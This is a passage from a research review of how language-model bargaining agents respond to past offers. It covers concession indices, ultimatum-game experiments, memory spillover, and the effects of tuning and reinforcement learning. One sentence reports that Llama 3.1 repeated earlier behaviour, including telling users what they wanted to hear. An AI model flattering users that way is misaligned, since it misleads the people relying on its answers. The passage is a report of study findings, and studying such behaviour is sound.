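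In free conversation, human buyers had an index of 0.64 and human sellers 0.72. Human negotiations lasted 5.6 turns on average, so buyers made most of their concessions in about two turns. GPT-4.1-mini had an index of 0.008 as a buyer, meaning it conceded more or less continuously. The other models ranged from 0.11 to 0.39 as buyers. As sellers, the models were much closer to people, with indices between 0.56 and 0.74. People typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, the seller's limit.

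A curve with four parameters can fit five or six offers well almost regardless of what produced them, so the individual fits are fragile. Shah and colleagues also describe the index in one place as the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede, but the formula doesn't measure that. The shape of a concession curve also can't show whether an agent responds to the other side. A buyer that raises its bid by $1,000 every turn regardless of what the seller does produces the same curve as one that raises its bid by $1,000 only because the seller has just conceded $1,000. The comparison shows that these models concede differently from people, but it isn't evidence for or against path dependence.

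Another experiment suggests that the models sometimes also ignored the future. Shah and colleagues tested six combinations of how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. When the instructions also described the house and the neighbourhood, GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000 in all six combinations, and GPT-4.1-nano within about $1,000 of the seller's best price. An agent this insensitive might do well in a test of subgame consistency merely because nothing in the situation affects its offers.

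Bargaining theory predicts that concessions depend on how much each side loses by waiting, but newer models can differ a great deal in how closely they follow this prediction. When Liang and Xu matched the leading models of different companies, Qwen3-Max buyers conceded between $5.5 and $6.7 a unit whatever the discount factors were. Gemini 3 Pro buyers conceded $7.6 when the seller was the more patient side and only $2.1 when the buyer was. If the same refused offer changed both models' concessions by the same amount, it would explain much more of Qwen's behaviour than of Gemini's.

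### Knowing what the other side wants

If agents respond to earlier offers because they are learning about the opponent, telling them about the opponent directly should help them. Cosentino and colleagues tested this by giving a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, with 100 car negotiations in each condition. They scored each side's result from 0, the point at which it would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

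When neither side had the list, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446. Giving the list to the seller alone raised the buyer's score by 0.069 (more than three standard errors) and lowered the seller's by 0.044 (about 1.7 standard errors). The seller's loss may be chance, but there is no sign of the gain one would expect from having the list. The share of negotiations that failed also rose, from 13 to 22 per cent. Giving the list to the buyer alone raised the buyer's score by only 0.016.

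The agents had understood the information, since their written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation. They then tended to give the other side what it wanted without getting anything in return. When the two sides preferred different options, for instance on the car model or interior, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price. Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to state what it would give and what it wanted in exchange before every offer. When both sides were informed, this raised the failure rate from 13 to 20 per cent and did not make the agreements significantly more efficient.

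This experiment didn't vary the history of offers, so it can't show path dependence or subgame inconsistency. It did show that Qwen3-235B could learn what the other side wanted, to some extent even without the list, but mostly used that knowledge to accommodate. This weakens one defence of path dependence, that an agent which changes its offer after a rejection has learned something and is using it to bargain better. A model like this could be wrong to raise its offer after a rejection even if it has correctly concluded that the opponent wants more.

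### Models that remain untested

The evidence is thinnest for the newest models, where it would be most useful. The comparison of a two-turn with a three-turn game used a GPT-4 preview from 2023, and no one seems to have repeated it with a later model. The experiment that fixed the asking price used Gemini 1.0 and 1.5. Oh and colleagues ran newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but to test a prompting method, not to measure anchoring. Cosentino and colleagues repeated their experiments only with DeepSeek-R1. The strongest models in these studies are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Liang and Xu tested, and companies have released stronger ones since. Liang and Xu note that their study includes no Claude, Llama or Grok models.

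Newer models may behave better in some ways but not others. Loss-making agreements fell from 19.2 per cent among the weakest models in Liang and Xu's study to none among the strongest, so blunders such as paying more than the asking price may well have disappeared. But the number of refused offers was highest among the strongest models. More reasoning shortened GPT-5.2's negotiations but had no significant effect on how the two sides divided the profit.

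## What AI agents carry from one bargaining game to the next

How a finished game can affect the next one depends on whether the partner is the same and what the agent can still read. If the agent meets the same partner again, the earlier game is evidence about that partner, and reacting to it can be good strategy. If the partner is new but the record of the earlier game is still in the context, the agent may learn from it about partners in general. If the partner is new and the experimenter has cleared the context, the earlier game can affect the next one only through stored notes or changes to the agent's weights.

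In the bargaining experiments described here, agents adapt to a partner they meet repeatedly. The evidence that past events still affect agents when they no longer matter comes from other tasks.

### Offers by agents with no past

To measure what an agent carries over, an experimenter needs to know what it offers when it has no earlier game to react to. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models propose how to divide sums from $10 to $10,000 in a one-shot ultimatum game. They started every trial with an empty context and ran 50 trials for each combination of model, sum and type of player. They also asked each model for the smallest share it would accept.

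| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

People offer slightly more than 40 per cent on average, so some of these models were much less generous than people and others were much more generous. None of the six is a leading model today, and Araujo and Uhlig ran all but GPT-5 mini on a consumer laptop.

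Offers differed greatly between prompts, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 72 points less when it advised a human proposer than when it played for itself. The DeepSeek model offered 27 points more to a human than to an AI, while Gemma offered 24 points less. Llama 3.2's offer fell by 13 points with each tenfold increase in the sum. If a second game has different stakes or describes the partner differently, those changes alone could shift an agent's offer substantially.

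In their written explanations, many of the models described rejection as the main danger and generous offers as a way to avoid it. These explanations don't reliably show how a model reached its offer, but they suggest that a rejection on record would raise the next offer.

### The same partner again

*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (Guo, 2023) found this pattern in the same GPT-4 preview that Bianchi and colleagues tested. Pairs of agents played five $100 ultimatum games in fixed roles, and from the second round their prompts listed both players' earlier choices and payoffs. The instructions told each agent to pretend to be a human who cared about payoffs, strategy, and either fairness or self-interest. Guo ran 100 pairs for each of the four combinations of proposer and responder instructions.

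Depending on the combination, proposers lowered their offers by an average of 0.8 to 3.7 points after an acceptance and raised them by 4.0 to 7.6 points after a rejection. (The 4.0 figure is based on only about three rejections.) Proposers did not know which kind of responder they faced, yet they offered selfish responders 1.9 points less on average. Offers to selfish responders fell throughout the game, while offers to responders who cared about fairness showed no downward trend in the last three rounds.

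The proposers could learn a responder's type only from the record of earlier rounds, so they must have adapted to their partners. They could have done this without forming beliefs about them, by following a fixed rule of offering less after each acceptance and more after each rejection. Selfish responders rejected less often, so this rule would have led to lower offers to them. Guo never replaced a responder between rounds, so we can't tell whether proposers would have treated a new one differently.

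The responders also used the record. Rejections peaked in the third round, and all 72 explanations for them mentioned the hope of better offers later. By Guo's averages, when a selfish proposer faced a responder who cared about fairness, the next offer rose by 4.9 points after a rejection and fell by 3.1 after an acceptance, a difference of 8. With two rounds left, rejecting would therefore gain the responder about 16 points in total. The average offer in these pairs was 31, so a typical rejection gave up about twice as many points as it gained. It could be worthwhile only if the responder also valued fairness for its own sake.

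Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, ran ultimatum games in Light Society, a simulator whose agents have demographic profiles drawn from an international survey. In a one-shot game, the average offer was 41.0 out of 100. When 300 pairs played ten rounds each, the average offer fell from 40.0 at the start to 26.9 in the last round. The rejection rate rose to 19.0 per cent in round seven, then fell to about 2 per cent by the end.

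Guan and colleagues did not set out to test subgame consistency, but their figures allow a rough test. Nothing follows the tenth round, so the remaining game is the same as the one-shot version, yet the average offer was 14 points lower. The first offer in the ten-round game was 40.0, so playing a longer game did not by itself lower offers, and the gap must have developed after the first round. This is path dependence, but it is reasonable because each proposer had seen its partner respond nine times by the tenth round. The comparison assumes that the agents knew the tenth round was the last. Guan and colleagues don't give the prompt for this game or name the model that played it.

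They also report averages for each round, not how each proposer changed its offer after a rejection. The average offer can fall even if proposers offer more after rejections. If proposers cut their offers by 2.5 points after an acceptance and raise them by 6 after a rejection, which is within the range Guo found, the average falls whenever responders reject fewer than 29 per cent of offers. In Light Society, the rejection rate never exceeded 19 per cent.

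Responders in both studies almost stopped rejecting offers in the final round. In Guo's experiment, only one of the 400 responders rejected the last offer. If responders had been rejecting low offers mainly as punishment, they should have continued, especially in Light Society, where offers were lowest in the final round. The earlier rejections look more like a tactic for getting better offers, though some pairs may have settled on amounts that both would accept.

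Experience with a partner can also make agents more generous. Guan and colleagues ran a repeated trust game, in which one player sends money that is tripled and the other decides how much to return. Both amounts rose over seven rounds. By contrast, *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that letting agents see more past rounds weakened their intention to cooperate in four games that pit individual gain against cooperation. Its agents knew they would very probably face the same opponents again, so even a long grudge might have been useful.

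### A new partner with the old record in view

Reacting to an old rejection can still be sensible when the partner changes. Suppose an agent is dividing 100 with a stranger whose minimum acceptable offer is either 20 or 40. Offering 40 leaves the agent 60 for certain. Offering 20 leaves it 80 if the stranger accepts and nothing otherwise, so the lower offer is better only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 75 per cent.

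The agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is dealing with a lenient population, in which 90 per cent of people accept 20, and a 30 per cent chance of a strict one, in which half do. The chance that a stranger accepts 20 is then 78 per cent, and the agent should offer 20. But if an earlier partner from the same population rejected 20, Bayes' rule gives

P(lenient | rejection) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32

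After one rejection by someone else, the chance that the next stranger accepts 20 falls to about 63 per cent, and the agent's best offer doubles to 40. This spillover is justified because both partners come from the same population.

Earlier text can also influence a model even when it contains no relevant information. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept a question fixed and varied how the model had behaved just before it. Llama 3.1 tended to repeat its earlier behaviour. The effect was clearer for refusing requests and for telling users what they wanted to hear than for making up facts. If the same tendency affects bargaining, an agent that has just rejected several offers from one partner may be too quick to reject the next partner's.

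*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue something because one has already paid for it. Mentioning an earlier investment had no detectable effect on the model's choices. They changed by at most 1.9 percentage points in any of 12 conditions, compared with about 35 points in people. However, the model was told that stopping was more cost-effective. A bargaining agent usually has to work out the best offer for itself, which may leave more room for an irrelevant number to affect the result.

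### How a stored record reaches the next offer

Clearing the context removes all of these influences unless the agent has a memory outside it. Suppose an agent has sold a product to three buyers for 60, 55 and 50, and is about to meet a fourth. Its memory can affect the next opening offer in four steps:

1. After each sale, the software saves the whole conversation, a few figures from it, or a lesson that the model writes.
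2. Before the next negotiation, the software selects what to retrieve. It may take everything, the latest entries or those that most resemble the new case.
3. The software copies the selected text into the new context.
4. The model reads this text together with the new instructions and writes an opening offer.

If the agent can see the three prices, it may open at 55 instead of 70. It may have learned what buyers will pay, but it may also be continuing a falling series of numbers or anchoring on one of them.

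*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) uses a prompt of this kind. The prompt tells the agent to begin a new negotiation "from scratch", then lists the deal prices and the agent's rewards from all previous negotiations and asks it to reflect on them and improve. In an experiment on path dependence, an agent with this prompt would start each new game with information from earlier ones, despite the instruction to start from scratch.

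Accurate records can still mislead an agent if others are left out. Suppose an agent demanded 70 out of 100 in ten ultimatum games and six responders accepted. It averaged 42 points a game, less than the 50 it would have earned from an equal split that everyone accepted. If its memory keeps only completed deals, every demand for 70 appears to have earned 70, which gives the agent a reason to repeat it. Listing the rewards from all ten games would correct this, because the four failures would appear as zeros.

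Summaries can also turn experience with one partner into a rule for all of them. If the three buyers in the earlier example were really one buyer in a hurry, a note that "buyers pay about 55" would mislead the agent in the next negotiation. *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade negotiation, stores profiles of individual partners as well as general notes on strategy, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a partner fails to deliver, the software can lower its estimate of that partner's reliability and shift later plans towards others. Lowering the estimate is learning about one partner, whereas changing the general notes could also affect negotiations with partners uninvolved in the failure.

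### Lessons from bad luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether a chance event can affect a later decision through a stored lesson, using a choice between two tools rather than a bargaining game. In each of 256 invented settings, a log recorded that one tool had worked 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the other 50 to 70 per cent. In a scripted earlier run, an agent used the better tool and it happened to fail. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the log and the latest result, and chose a tool for the next run.

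Across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time with this lesson in memory, but only 0.4 per cent with an irrelevant note instead. Both groups knew about the failure, so the lesson added no evidence about the tools. When the latest result was a success, sessions with the same lesson chose the worse tool only 0.2 per cent of the time. The lesson therefore changed choices when combined with news of the failure.

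Some of this caution may be reasonable, because a recent failure can signal a continuing fault. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points in settings where the log did not indicate whether failures were independent, and 4 points where it indicated that they were. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39 per cent of the time after reading the lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The lesson had almost no effect when the worse tool had happened to succeed. Models then chose that tool 0.4 per cent of the time with the lesson and 0.3 per cent with the irrelevant note.

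Changing the instructions for writing lessons reduced the problem. The rate fell from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent when the instructions included a reminder that one outcome does not prove a decision right or wrong, and to 3.1 per cent with a neutral instruction that allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change.

An agent might make a similar mistake in bargaining. Suppose nine in ten responders accept an offer of 40 out of 100, but the agent meets one who rejects it. The agent stores the lesson that 40 is too low and offers 50 from then on. Even if everyone accepts 50, its average earnings fall from 54 points to 50. Some adjustment could be sensible, because a rejection is usually more informative than a random tool failure. Nakayashiki's percentages also may not apply to bargaining.

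### Memories of unrelated tasks

Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Shachi*, tested whether agents' memories of one task would affect their behavior in an unrelated one. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini first took part in a simulated social network or economy. The researchers then tested them for cognitive biases without clearing their memories, and compared their scores with those of agents with empty memories.

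Agents from the social network put more weight on immediate rewards and favoured their own group more. Agents from the economy were less averse to losses and showed a stronger endowment effect, which means they valued things more because they owned them. Similar shifts could affect bargaining, since an impatient agent should settle for less and an agent that values its property more should ask a higher price.

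This is evidence of spillover through memory, but it comes from a questionnaire-style test, an old model and only three repetitions. Kuroki and colleagues didn't test agents with neutral text in memory, so part of the effect may come from the longer context. But extra text alone is unlikely to explain all of it, because memories of the two simulations changed different biases.

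## How training shapes an agent's response to the past

An agent that starts with an empty context and no stored notes can still respond to a rejected offer in a way it learned in training. Developers usually train a language model in stages, and the model could learn something different about rejection in each stage.

In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The text includes haggling, quarrels and textbook solutions to the ultimatum game. From this text, the model could learn that people retaliate after an insulting offer, that they concede a little after a refusal, and that game theorists recommend neither. This stage produces a base model.

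Developers then tune the base model towards answers that people prefer, typically by training it on example answers and then rewarding it for answers that get high scores from human raters or from a model trained to imitate them. A rater can see whether a reply is polite and fair, but usually not whether it earns the most money. Tuning could therefore make a model more conciliatory after a rejection without teaching it that the rejection is irrelevant.

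In a standard mathematical description of this tuning, the tuned model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(base model's probability) × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's score and β sets how closely the model must stay to the base model. Suppose a base model makes a hostile counteroffer 40 per cent of the time after an insulting offer and 5 per cent of the time after a reasonable one, and raters score a friendly counteroffer 2 points higher. With β at 1, the tuned model is hostile about 8 per cent of the time after the insult and under 1 per cent of the time after the reasonable offer. The effect of history has shrunk from 35 percentage points to about 8. If the raters had preferred a firm answer to an insult, tuning would have increased it.

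Some developers add reinforcement learning on a particular task. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In bargaining, the score usually depends on the final price. Training on that score could teach a model to ignore the past, but only if reacting to the past lowers its score against the opponent it trains with.

### Base and tuned models as predictors of people

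Base models predict people's reactions to a history of offers much better than tuned models do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and its tuned version. Each model predicted 10,050 human decisions in four families of games. Of these decisions, 1,788 came from an alternating-offers game with discounting, in which people accepted or rejected offers from a language model that appeared under a human name.

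The researchers gave each model the rules and the record up to the decision, then read off the probabilities it assigned to "accept" and "reject" as the next word. Within each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with the human decisions won. The researchers left out pairs in which either model rarely produced a valid answer or both predicted poorly. They also ran the comparison on one-shot games and on choices between lotteries.

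| Human decisions | Pairs won by the base model | Pairs won by the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated two-option games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-option games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Tuned models did better than base models when there was no history, but this reversed once there was some. Prompt format doesn't explain the reversal, because base models still won about five times as often across the four main families when both models read the same plain text. Telling the models to be selfish or emotional, or to predict what a human would do, didn't close the gap either. In bargaining, the typical difference in correlation grew from 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 among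 those with 14 billion or more.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts models towards how people ought to behave and away from retaliation and reciprocity. In the one-shot games, both the tuned models' predictions and people's choices were closer to Nash equilibrium, which helps explain why tuned models predicted people's choices better there.

However, base models' advantage in the later rounds may not come from reading the history. Stubborn people are probably overrepresented in those rounds, as in other experiments with several stages, and base models might simply be better at predicting such people. Removing the earlier offers from the later-round prompts would test this, since any advantage that comes from the history should then disappear.

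The result suggests that base models learn a good deal about how people react to rejected offers, and that tuned models make less use of it. The prompt puts the model in the person's position, so its probabilities resemble decisions of its own, but the study measured only how well they matched human decisions, not how either kind of model bargains. A tuned model would predict badly if it ignored the record, but it would also predict badly if it became more lenient after an insult, when people become harsher, and it would then still be strongly path dependent. All the decisions were acceptances or rejections, so they contain no evidence about counteroffers.

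### Rewarding consistency with earlier offers

Developers can design a reward that makes past offers matter. Bergemann and colleagues trained the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3 to haggle over consumer goods. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. Each training example was a single move with the earlier moves as context, so the models could also learn any inconsistent reactions to refusals that DeepSeek-R1 had. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, whose weights stayed fixed.

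A model could earn a reward of up to 2.5 points: 1 for issuing valid commands, up to 1 for its share of the gain from the deal, and up to 0.5 for consistency with earlier offers. It lost 0.25 if it accepted a deal worse than one it had rejected, and another 0.25 if it proposed terms worse for the opponent than those the opponent had already refused.

Suppose the model has refused an offer of 30 per cent of the gain, and the opponent's last offer gives it 20 per cent. Accepting would add 0.20 to its reward but incur a penalty of 0.25, so it does better to reject the offer and get nothing. If it had not refused the earlier offer, it would do better to accept the 20 per cent. This resembles Fershtman and Seidmann's commitment rule, but with a penalty instead of a prohibition. The penalty is larger than the reward for any share below 25 per cent, and after reinforcement learning the buyers' deals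 with GPT-4.1 gave them only 20 to 22 per cent on average. The published deal rates and shares don't show whether the models learned to refuse such deals.

The results below are for the larger model in negotiations where a profitable deal was possible. The shares include only negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Role and stage | Deals with GPT-4.1 | Share against GPT-4.1 | Deals with o3-mini | Share against o3-mini |
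|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, before training | 97.3% | 23.3% | 95.3% | 13.0% |
| Buyer, after imitation | 71.8% | 44.8% | 64.3% | 36.8% |
| Buyer, after reinforcement | 95.5% | 22.0% | 93.5% | 13.0% |
| Seller, before training | 97.3% | 39.4% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| Seller, after imitation | 49.3% | 58.0% | 41.0% | 61.0% |
| Seller, after reinforcement | 99.0% | 40.2% | 95.5% | 37.8% |

Imitation training made the model hold out for better terms, and reinforcement learning reversed this. The same pattern appeared against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward, because walking away always earned nothing from the deal itself, while closing a deal might earn something.

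The proposed explanation, an incentive to close deals, fits only some of the results. A model's average gain, including failed negotiations, is its deal rate multiplied by its share. Against GPT-4.1, reinforcement learning raised this figure from 29 to 40 per cent for the larger model as a seller. But the figure fell from 32 to 21 per cent for the larger model as a buyer, from 35 to 14 for the smaller model as a buyer, and from 43 to 25 for the smaller model as a seller. In these three cases, training reduced the gain it was supposed to reward. The reinforcement stage may have erased some of what the models had learned by imitation.

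Bergemann and colleagues report that, late in reinforcement learning, the models opened aggressively and conceded step by step, but the paper gives no figures for these changes. When no profitable deal existed, the smaller model sold at a loss in 6.5 per cent of negotiations with o3-mini, an unfamiliar opponent, up from 4.0 per cent before training.

### Rewarding only the final price

A second experiment tracked opening offers throughout training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as a buyer. The seller ran on the same model but did not learn, and software prevented it from selling below cost. There was no imitation stage. When a profitable deal was possible, the buyer's reward was

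reward = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

A buyer with a budget of 100 who paid 70 for something that cost the seller 60 earned a reward of 0.75. A buyer who failed to reach a deal earned 0, and one who offered more than the budget ended the negotiation and received −1. The reward is "verifiable" because a program can calculate it without anyone judging the conversation.

Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. Over the first 12 training iterations its opening offers fell sharply, and between iterations 12 and 20 they were so low that negotiations often ended without a deal. It then raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered. From iteration 30 to 60 it lowered them again, but about 90 per cent of negotiations still succeeded, and they lasted longer.

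One test product shows how training changed the buyer's concessions. The buyer had a budget of $56. Before training, it offered $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it went straight to $56. After training, it opened at $10, rose to $25 and then to $30, and bought the product at that price.

Liu and colleagues attribute the late improvement to better persuasion. But the seller might have been giving in to repeated refusals, whatever the buyer said. The buyer's words and prices changed together during training, so the deal rates can't be used to separate their effects.

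The trained buyer averaged a reward of 0.77 against the kind of seller it had trained with and 0.41 against GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training. The share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 92 to 75 per cent. These drops don't necessarily mean that the buyer had learned tricks specific to its training opponent, because GPT-5.4 is a tougher seller for other buyers too. When GPT-5.4 was the buyer, its reward fell from 0.40 against the first kind of seller to 0.18 against GPT-5.4 as the seller.

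The trained buyer also faced sellers instructed to behave in particular ways. It earned 0.70 against one that begged, 0.50 against one that insulted it and 0.12 against one that refused to concede. It did better than every other buyer in all three cases, but its low score against the third seller shows how much its results depended on the seller eventually conceding.

### When a learned response fails

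Both experiments used an algorithm that runs several negotiations over the same item with the same limits and compares their rewards. Training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the better negotiations and lowers it for the worse ones. Because each negotiation gets a single score, a refusal that achieved nothing gets as much credit as the offer that secured the deal.

Training can teach a model a response to past offers that is right only for the opponent it trained against. Suppose a buyer values a product at 100, and the seller has come down from 90 to 80. Accepting gives the buyer 20. Refusing gives the buyer 40 if the seller then comes down to 60, and nothing if the seller walks away. Refusing is better if the chance of that further concession is above 50 per cent.

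If the training seller makes another concession 90 per cent of the time, refusing earns an average of 36, and the buyer learns to keep refusing whenever the price has just fallen. Another seller might reach its limit at 80 and make a further concession only 30 per cent of the time. Against that seller, refusing earns an average of 12, while accepting earns 20. The buyer can't tell the two sellers apart from the record of offers, which is identical in both cases. Training on the final reward taught it to expect another concession after a price fall, but not that the chance of one could differ between sellers.

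Bergemann and colleagues suggest training against a variety of opponents. This would reward a model for inferring from the record which kind of opponent it faces. The model might then bargain better with unfamiliar opponents and react more strongly to past offers, because more of its reactions would be reasonable inferences. To see whether any unreasonable reaction remained, an experimenter would need to fix the opponent's rule and reveal it to the model.

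### Training against a copy

In self-play training, the opponent changes as the model learns. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, applied self-play to conflicts of values instead of the division of money. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model discussed a dilemma, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator. The copies had opposing outlooks, such as strict adherence to rules and willingness to improvise. One copy learned from the discussion, while the other was frozen at the model's current stage of training.

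GPT-4o-mini judged whether the copies had agreed on a concrete plan within seven turns. It scored each agreed plan from 0 to 5 on how well it expanded people's ability to act, individually and together, and gave a 0 when the copies failed to agree. Anantaprayoon and colleagues report that training substantially improved the model's ability to resolve conflicts, and that its plans scored about as well on the underlying values as those of a model trained without negotiation.

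The same method could produce an unstable response to refusals if it were applied to bargaining over money. Suppose the frozen copy always gives in after two refusals. The learner finds that refusing twice wins a concession, and soon the next frozen copy also refuses twice. The two then fail to agree until the learner starts conceding earlier or holding out longer. Separate training runs could settle on different habits that work between copies that share them but fail with other agents. Bergemann and colleagues kept their opponent fixed partly to avoid this kind of mutual adaptation, which also matters when copies meet after deployment.

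To save memory, Anantaprayoon and colleagues showed the model only the two most recent turns of dialogue. A refusal in the first turn could therefore affect the fifth only through what the copies said in between. A model trained this way gets no direct practice at responding to old refusals, though it might still respond to them if it were later shown the whole dialogue.

### Do newer models come closer to equilibrium?

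Developers change how they train models from one generation to the next, so comparing generations might show where training is leading. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including a five-round alternating-offers game. The main results combine the negotiation games into one measure of how much each model demanded, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.51 when models played each other. These results don't compare generations on the alternating-offers game, so they provide no evidence that newer models are closer to equilibrium in it.

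The cooperation games show no common trend either. In most of them, a selfish player who reasons backward from a known last round never cooperates. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano, but GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. Some of these differences may come from the experiment's design. The largest models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial in each condition, while the smaller ones also played each other.

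Models also differed in how they responded to a partner's last move:

| Model | Cooperation after the partner cooperated | Cooperation after the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Such responses are hardest to justify in the tenth and final round, because there is no later play to influence. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in round ten. The rates in the table would produce that 56.9 per cent if Opus's partners had cooperated in about 59 per cent of cases in round nine. If those rates did hold in round ten, Opus was still responding to its partners' earlier moves.

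That could be reciprocity. To call it subgame inconsistency, Affonso would need to compare it with how Opus plays the same game once, against a partner with no record.

The closest evidence on alternating offers is Liang and Xu's finding that stronger models did not agree sooner. This does not support the idea that more capable models approach equilibrium by themselves, though the models differed in much more than training.

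### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests one model on the same continuation game at successive points in its training. An experimenter could run the consistency test on the base model, the tuned model and several versions saved during reinforcement learning. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, useful points would be iterations 0, 12, 20, 30 and 60, where the buyer's opening offers changed direction or training ended. A simpler version could use the 120 pairs from Shapira and colleagues, which already provide two points each.

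All versions of a model should receive the same replayed rejection, because training changes which offers a model refuses. The answer format also matters, because base models in Shapira's experiment reliably gave valid answers only when the prompt ended with a partly completed, structured answer for them to fill in. With a looser ending, the probability of a valid answer fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent.

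If the effect of a rejected offer is already large in the base model, the model probably learned it from human text. If the effect shrinks after tuning, raters' preferences may have suppressed it. If it appears only during reinforcement learning, the reward or the training opponent is the more likely cause. The experimenter could then repeat that stage with one of them changed, for example by removing Bergemann's penalty for accepting less than a refused offer, or by using an opponent whose concessions don't depend on earlier offers.

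Each training run is only one observation of the training method's effect. If a second run with a different random starting point produces a model that responds differently to rejection, running more tests on the first model won't show which response is typical.

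## Bargaining between copies of one model

Many clients can use the same trained model, so a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may have the same weights. Given the same context, they would choose each possible reply with the same probability. In a negotiation their contexts differ, because one is told to buy and the other to sell, and each may have private information and its own record of the talks. The copies therefore share the same tendencies, including any in how they respond to rejected offers, but they may make different choices.

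*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) shows how differently copies of one model can act. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented different groups, and each was told to earn as much as possible for its own. One publicly requested one of four plans, another chose which plan to offer, and then all three voted on it. Unless the vote was unanimous, every group got a fallback payoff. In one game, the fallback paid the three groups 41, 42 and 42. The second representative requested a plan paying 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered one paying 77, 33 and 71, and the second voted against it.

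In all 60 games, the representative at risk of a loss requested a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer offered one only six times. Choosing at random would have produced about 30 such offers, since two of the four plans benefited everyone. The model could recognise a bad offer when voting, having voted correctly on all 12 decisive ballots in a screening test, but it apparently did not consider how a copy of itself would vote when it made proposals. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, the number of such offers rose to 31, though the proposer may simply have picked a plan marked with a three.

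### Quick deals and long delays

Copies can settle quickly if they expect the same division. Suppose a model offers 40 out of 100 when it proposes and accepts 40 or more when it responds. Two copies of this model agree in the first stage and lose nothing to delay. A different model that accepts only 50 or more would refuse the offer, and with a discount factor of 0.9, only 90 would remain to divide in the second stage.

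Araujo and Uhlig's figures for one-shot ultimatum games illustrate this advantage. Each of their six models offered more on average than the average minimum it would accept, so copies of the same model should usually agree. In 10 of the 30 mixed pairings, the proposer's average offer is below the responder's average minimum, including all five in which GPT-5 mini is the proposer. These comparisons use averages, so they can't predict actual agreement rates.

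A shared habit can also delay a deal. Suppose each copy demands 60 per cent of what remains, refuses anything under 50 per cent, and lowers its demand to 50 per cent only after two refusals. Copy B refuses A's demands in stages 1 and 3, and A refuses B's in stages 2 and 4. In stage 5, A proposes an equal split and B accepts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sum has shrunk from 100 to 65.6 (100 × 0.9⁴), so each copy gets 32.8. B would have done better by accepting 40 in stage 1. Against a model that accepts 40, A would have received 60 immediately.

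A's demands are path dependent. Without a deadline, A faces the same remaining game each time it proposes, except for the size of the sum being divided, yet it demands 60 per cent twice and then 50 per cent.

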